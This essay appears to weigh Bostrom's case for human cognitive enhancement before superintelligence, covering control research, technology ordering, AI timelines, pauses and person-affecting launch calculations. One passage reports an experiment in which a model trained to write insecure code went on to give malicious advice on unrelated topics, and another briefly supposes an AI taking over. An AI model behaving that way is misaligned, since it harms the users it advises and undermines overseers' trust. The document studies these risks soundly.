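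Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, applied this reasoning to enhancement in the same year. He expected people to adopt any powerful method widely, which would speed up growth and science in general, and he leaned "sadly" towards the view that slower growth was safer. He also doubted that solving the control problem required people far more intelligent than any alive. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against the builders of unsafe AI.

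Katja Grace, who later ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book, replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth has the opposite effect to the one Yudkowsky described. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately, which helps most with work that is hard to divide. On her view, growth is like slowing down time, because self-driving cars and better coffee lids give researchers more time for research.

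Grace is right that growth doesn't simply shorten everyone's deadline. But she tries to answer only the point about dividing up work, and growth would still fund more computing power. She also concedes that her argument would fail if growth sped up other activities but not people's ability to think and prepare, though she doubts this is the case.

Enhancement would improve thinking directly, so that worry doesn't apply. This makes Muehlhauser's step from growth to enhancement doubtful. If control research consists of long chains of difficult insights, adding researchers won't speed it up much, but making each of them better at thinking might. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, Yudkowsky himself sees enhancement as perhaps the main way out once people have managed to delay advanced AI. The essay also argues, much as Bostrom does, that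 people can try repeatedly to build powerful AI and learn from each failure, but may have only one chance to make it safe, so they would need the brainpower to get the theory right beforehand.

The same author's *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects arguments on the other side, not all of which the author believes. People building AI always have something to try, because they can run experiments, combine ideas from different projects and borrow from neighbouring fields. A new idea about safety often just rules out some solutions. More brainpower may therefore speed up building AI more than learning to control it. The essay also suggests that safety research benefits mostly from extremely intelligent people, while people only somewhat more intelligent than average can contribute to building AI.

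This last point may help Bostrom, because a rise in the average has its largest proportional effect on the rarest abilities. Suppose that everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, about the gain that selecting the best of ten embryos might now offer, and that the spread stayed the same. The number of people above 130 would rise about 2.75 times, and the number above 145 about 4.2 times. If control research depends on the second group and machine research on the first, the pool of potential control researchers would grow by a larger proportion. But Muehlhauser doubted that control research depends on very high IQs, and nobody has good evidence either way.

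### Would smarter people see the danger?

Bostrom's claim that enhanced people would take the control problem more seriously is weaker, because a society of enhanced individuals could still neglect existential risks. On page 55 he describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", and says that a group can be extremely intelligent without having it. He imagines an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects existential risks and collapses after a short burst of growth.

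His evidence for the claim is anecdotal. In a note to page 236 he says that people with a serious interest in the control problem seem to come disproportionately from one extreme of the intelligence distribution, though he admits there could be other explanations. Even if he is right that worried people tend to be very intelligent, his argument depends on very intelligent people being worried, and most of them don't seem to be. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that several million people have IQs above 145, and points out that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, although they must have heard about AI by now. Money and careers explain some of this, but they would influence enhanced people too.

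Muehlhauser similarly wasn't convinced that rationality and philosophical skill reliably improve with IQ above about 140, and he thought a lack of those skills was the more likely obstacle to safe AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares the danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go further in the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. They argue that the growth of knowledge is already making it too likely that we will die soon, and that cognitive enhancement would make matters worse. Their fears include cheaper nuclear bombs and deadlier pathogens.

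*HIA and X-risk part 1* replies that good judgement is itself a difficult mental task. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can tell from the first thousand cases of a pandemic how soon to worry, and a sufficiently intelligent AI researcher might recognise danger in the same way. The essay also uses the reversal test, an argument from Bostrom's earlier work on enhancement. Few people think that making everyone *less* intelligent would reduce existential risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence is probably safer.

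The reversal test is a useful check on status quo bias, but the present level of intelligence might be special because laws, professional norms and habits of persuasion have grown up around people with roughly today's abilities. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that a sudden change could weaken society's ability to regulate dangerous research, especially if enhancement became a bitter political issue. A slow rise in intelligence would be less disruptive. In either case, Bostrom can't assume that a higher IQ brings the foresight his argument needs.

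### What if control research is mostly experimental?

Bostrom says on page 236 that the role of trial and error in solving the control problem "seems quite limited", but much of today's safety research is almost entirely trial and error. Researchers train language models, provoke them into misbehaving and test whether a remedy works. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. They found that it also began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, which would have been hard to work out from theory.

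These experiments may still miss the hardest part of the problem. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that most of the important difficulties will appear only in systems with general intelligence at or above the human level, so researchers learn little from tests on weaker models. If that is right, Bostrom's premise still holds, because the theory has to come first.

Bostrom now gives experiments a much larger role. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that considers only the interests of existing people, he models how safety research might progress before and after developers have a system capable of general intelligence. He assumes moderate progress before that point, because researchers don't have access to the system that matters. Afterwards they have "the real artifact to work with", so they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures while slowly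 increasing its capabilities, and perhaps use it to help with the research. He assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a gradual slowdown. These are only assumptions in a model, but they are hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2014.

If control research is largely experimental, the 53 units in the illustration look optimistic, but it doesn't follow that the figure should be 27. Learning to avoid war takes calendar time, whereas safety experiments need models to experiment on, and enhancement would make those models available sooner, along with everything else. About 40 units seems a reasonable guess, which would leave (a) roughly unchanged.

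But Bostrom's newer picture makes (b) more important. If a large part of safety progress happens in the months after a dangerous system exists, much depends on the people who design the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release the system. In one version of the model, Bostrom assumes that tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one, so a system could pass most of them and still be very dangerous. Better judgement would be valuable then, although AI systems might supply some of it. It would also be wasted if competition left developers no time to pause.

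### Bostrom's verdict

In the book, Bostrom writes that "we might tentatively conclude" that cognitive enhancement is desirable, at least for the risks of an intelligence explosion. He thinks similar reasoning applies to other existential risks that call for foresight and reliable abstract thought. He doesn't extend it to challenges that people meet by adapting to experience, or by letting cultures and institutions mature over several generations.

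He sounded a little more confident in a 2014 article for The Conversation, under the subheading "Competent humans first, please". He suggested that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to enhance humanity's own biological cognition first, through methods such as genetic engineering. He also wanted new institutions to improve collective intelligence and wisdom, which partly answers the worry about clever people with poor judgement. He didn't expect any of this to help people keep up with machines, and he accepted that machines would overtake them somewhat sooner as a result. On balance, he still preferred to have "a more competent breed of human" oversee the transition.

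## In what order should the technologies come, and in what order are they coming?

Bostrom would like more capable people to oversee the arrival of machine superintelligence, so enhancement would have to come first. In chapter 14 he offers general ways of thinking about the order of technologies, starting with a different pair.

### Superintelligence and nanotechnology

Advanced nanotechnology would let people build materials and machines molecule by molecule. Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come first, because it could reduce the risks of nanotechnology but not the other way around (pp. 230–231). A well-built superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people do and would know when to take precautions.

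Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence 20%, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology.

- Superintelligence first: 0.8, or an 80% chance of survival
- Nanotechnology first: 0.9 × 0.8, or a 72% chance of survival

This argument for hurrying assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever people build it. If the extra years cut its risk from 20% to below about 11%, developing nanotechnology first would be safer. Bostrom expects the risk to fall significantly over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem when he wrote, and most of their best ideas about it were less than ten years old. Countries might also learn to cooperate better in the meantime. He therefore leans towards superintelligence arriving later, especially if it is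 much more dangerous than the other technologies.

*Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 guide from Grace's reading group, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We can detect about 10^22 stars and no alien civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is ahead of us, we will probably fail at it too. The hard step is unlikely to be superintelligence, because a machine that took over would also spread through space, where we could see it. We should therefore worry more about other dangers, particularly those that come before AI. This would be a good reason to hurry if we knew the hard step was ahead of us, but that step may have been the origin of life.

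### When one technology brings another

In a technology coupling, developing one technology tends to bring about another, either because the second is a necessary step toward the first or because it is an obvious next use of the first. Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation.

Even if emulation would be the safest kind of machine intelligence, funding it could be a mistake, because partial emulations would probably lead to AI before anyone completed a full one. The result might be "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without reproducing any particular person. Artificial neurons are an earlier example of such borrowing, since they came from the study of real ones. Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to be less safe than AI designed from scratch, because its makers could imitate what they didn't understand and it wouldn't have human motives by default.

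Even if an emulation project succeeded, humanity would still have to survive a second transition, to AI, which would eventually be more powerful than emulations. The calculation is the same as for nanotechnology. If emulation carries a 10% risk and AI would carry a 20% risk if it came first, developing emulation first is safer only if it lowers the risk from AI to below about 11%.

Bostrom thinks developing brain emulation before AI might help a good deal with the control problem. If the first emulations ran 100,000 times faster than a brain and their makers were six months ahead of everyone else, the emulations could work on the problem for the equivalent of 50,000 years. But he finds it very unclear which path is safer overall. He thinks developing emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans' ability to manage AI.

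### Do the same problems apply to enhanced people?

Genetic enhancement is less closely coupled to AI than emulation is. Embryo selection may eventually produce better AI researchers, but it doesn't show anyone how to design an AI. Brain implants are more like emulation in this respect, because they would provide detailed recordings of brain activity.

The spillover Bostrom names on page 238 is faster progress in selecting and engineering other traits. On page 39, for example, he imagines governments encouraging parents outside the ruling clan to select for obedience, conformity or cowardice. A population selected this way would be badly suited to challenging a reckless AI project, however intelligent its members were. There is already a milder link between selecting for intelligence and selecting for other traits, since companies that predict embryos' intelligence also predict their height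 and eye colour.

Enhancement first also means two transitions, but the first looks much gentler. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, so controlling them wouldn't be a new kind of problem. They accept that a team of geniuses assigned to build superintelligence might try to seize power. They would want its members to be visibly altruistic, its institutions to be well designed, and the enhancement to be slow.

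Genetic enhancement would almost certainly be gradual, which would give society time to adapt. So, considering only safety, enhancement is a better technology to have before AI than emulation is.

### Which will come first?

On page 43 Bostrom adds up the delays before genetic enhancement could have much effect on society. The last column of the table counts the same delays from 2026.

| Step | Bostrom's estimate in 2014 | From 2026 |
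|---|---|---|
| Gather enough genetic data | 5–10 years | Largely done for one round of selection |
| Build up significant use | 10 years | 10 years |
| Children grow up and start work | 20–25 years | 20–25 years |
| Total | 35–45 years | 30–35 years |
| Effect on society begins | 2049–2059 | 2056–2061 |

Bostrom concluded that enhancing human minds was unlikely to have a significant effect before the middle of the century. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, he cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Even on the figures of the time, such machines had about an even chance of arriving before enhanced people could make much difference. Bostrom had no strong opinion about the date and thought it could be much earlier or much later.

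The first few enhanced people could start work sooner than the table suggests. A child whose parents select the embryo now will turn 20 in about 2047. Embryo selection might also spread quickly once people see results. Before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, 18% of Americans said they would use IVF if they were infertile, and shortly afterwards 53% said they would.

Much larger gains depend on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which scientists have not yet achieved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, says the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that help determine which genes are active in a cell. An embryo needs the right marks to develop healthily, and scientists don't yet fully know what they are or how to put them in place. Bostrom allows at least ten years between showing that such a method works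 in the laboratory and using it in clinics. If scientists showed this in 2030, the first children born through the method would turn 20 in about 2060.

Forecasts for AI have moved in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers include former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecast dates moved slightly earlier again in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the group thought an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027, when a child from an embryo chosen today would be a baby.

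*FAQ*, a 2026 essay by an advocate of genetic enhancement, rejects confident predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within 15 years. It argues that AI systems got most of their abilities by imitating human work, that they need many more examples than people do, and that their help with coding won't greatly speed up the most important research. The point about imitation is weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems no human had proved. The essay accepts that genetic enhancement would be "almost totally useless" if AGI did arrive within 15 years.

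The essay illustrates its case with a constant chance of AGI each year. Its two rates give these chances that enhanced children would grow up in time:

| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI by 2047 | No AGI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 3% |

The essay argues that small chances like these are still worth pursuing. Suppose enhancement would end the danger from AGI in 50 years, and extra work could shorten that to 40. If the annual risk is 5%, this would reduce total existential risk by about 5 percentage points, and if it is 10%, by about 1 point. These are large benefits for a neglected field, but they assume enhancement is certain to succeed once it arrives. With a one-in-five chance of success, they would fall to about 1 point and 0.2 points. A commenter on *New cause area* makes the more basic objection that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be an active researcher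 for 20 to 25 years, and that the argument is much weaker if AGI comes sooner.

### Holding AI back

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first and then explore several ways forward, of which enhancement seems to them the most promising. They think that people a step or two beyond Einstein might become much better at noticing their own rationalisations and telling a real solution from one that only sounds clever. But because those people might still need years or decades to solve the control problem, Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't work as a plan "that can run alongside AI development".

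In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a less drastic proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group wants the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and wants AI companies to be open about almost everything except the numerical weights of their models. This would give society ten more years to prepare, but that is too short for embryo selection to help much, since a child from an embryo chosen today would be only 13 in 2040.

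A company that paused alone could gain far less time. Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper that a leading developer can wait only until its competitors catch up, and that any current lead is only a matter of months. Governments would have to enforce a twenty-year halt. He warns that enforcement could push AI work into secret or military programmes, or lead to a totalitarian system of control. Faster computers and better algorithms might also accumulate during the halt and make progress explosive when it ended, or the halt might never end.

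These drawbacks are serious, but they don't show that a long halt would be worse than no halt. *FAQ* adds that a pause is wasted if nobody uses it to work on a lasting solution. Enhanced people would arrive too late without a long pause, and the pause might be pointless without enhancement or some other route to safety.

### Enhancing adults

Benson-Tilsen surveys several methods that work on adults, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors might edit the genes in adult brain cells, but getting the editing tools into the brain is difficult, the tools can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. The survey's optimistic ceiling is a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30–45 IQ points. Doctors might also use signalling molecules to restore some of a child's ability to learn, though the side effects are unknown and some of that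 ability may be permanently lost.

Surgeons could also use implants to add connections between distant parts of one brain. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this would take more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving. Connecting two people's brains might take only about a hundredth as many. Existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

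A safe way to give working scientists another 30 IQ points would be far more useful in the next decade than choosing embryos. Nobody has one, and *FAQ* expects that finding one could take decades without a very large investment. Geneticists can learn from the natural variation among billions of people, whereas an experiment on one adult might take a year and produce a single data point. Animal experiments are little help because no good measure of animal intelligence carries over to humans. Bostrom similarly says on page 42 that gene therapy for adults could in principle work sooner but would be much harder and probably less effective.

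### Using AI to improve human judgement

Bostrom says on page 232 that most of his remarks about cognitive enhancement also apply to non-biological ways of making people better at working out what is true. AI could do this by helping people find mistakes, compare arguments and make forecasts. Scientists can already use such tools.

AI research assistants are the form of human enhancement most closely tied to progress in AI. A better assistant usually comes from a more capable AI model, and AI companies can use the same model to build its successor. As with smarter humans, whether these assistants make people safer depends on how much of their work goes into controlling AI rather than making it more powerful.

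Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can solve the control problem for us. They argue that an AI able to succeed where the best researchers have failed would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Its makers would also have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposals were safe.

This is a strong argument against handing the whole problem to AI, but a weaker one against using AI for parts of it. People can check a proof, repeat an experiment or examine a flaw that an AI has pointed out. Enhanced humans would raise a similar difficulty, because ordinary people might be unable to follow their reasoning either. Yudkowsky and Soares would trust enhanced humans more because they would share our basic motives. That is an advantage of enhancing people, but it won't be available for decades unless a method for enhancing adults works.

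AI might also speed up enhancement research, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that systems designed for biotechnology could help. But these systems couldn't make children grow up faster.

### The case for hurrying

The argument for waiting looks weaker from the person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who exist already or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom notes (p. 245) that nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century by default. A successful superintelligence could probably keep them alive and healthy indefinitely, so they have a personal reason to want it soon. From this perspective he favours faster progress in computer hardware, which he considers undesirable from the impersonal perspective.

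Bostrom develops this argument in his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. He also assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when:

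(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. But the calculation compares launching at once with never launching, and it is often better to wait while researchers reduce the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time can be rearranged into a simple rule. Launch when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1 in 40 a year, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The formula gives these results:

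| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the first row, where safety research is slow, the model's best option from this perspective is to launch at once despite a 50% chance of killing everyone, because too many people would die of other causes during the wait.

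The same assumptions allow a rough test of a twenty-year halt to make time for enhancement. About 39% of people now alive would die in that time. Even if the halt removed all of the risk from superintelligence, it would increase average life expectancy only if launching immediately carried a risk above about 38%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than that, so they could favour the halt even by this measure, but someone who put the risk at 10% could not.

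Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, as does refusing to gamble the years one already has for a chance of many more. A large improvement in the quality of life shortens it, and so does giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, they might reasonably wait 50 years. *Superintelligence 27* had argued in 2015 that people who expect very long lives from other technologies should become cautious about existential risk again.

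In the more detailed versions of the model, the best plan is often to develop a system capable of AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety research goes fastest just after developers have such a system. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Such a pause could allow a great deal of testing, but it would be too short for a generation of enhanced children to grow up.

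The book already said that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, but the paper gives that perspective more emphasis. In 2014 Bostrom gave it about a page and drew his main conclusions from the impersonal perspective, which he now leaves for future work. He has since said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. The paper therefore doesn't withdraw his earlier case for enhancement, though a reader who followed its practical advice would have little use for the slowest kind of enhancement.

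In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the change of emphasis reckless. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and that the model omits many people's concern for future generations. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.
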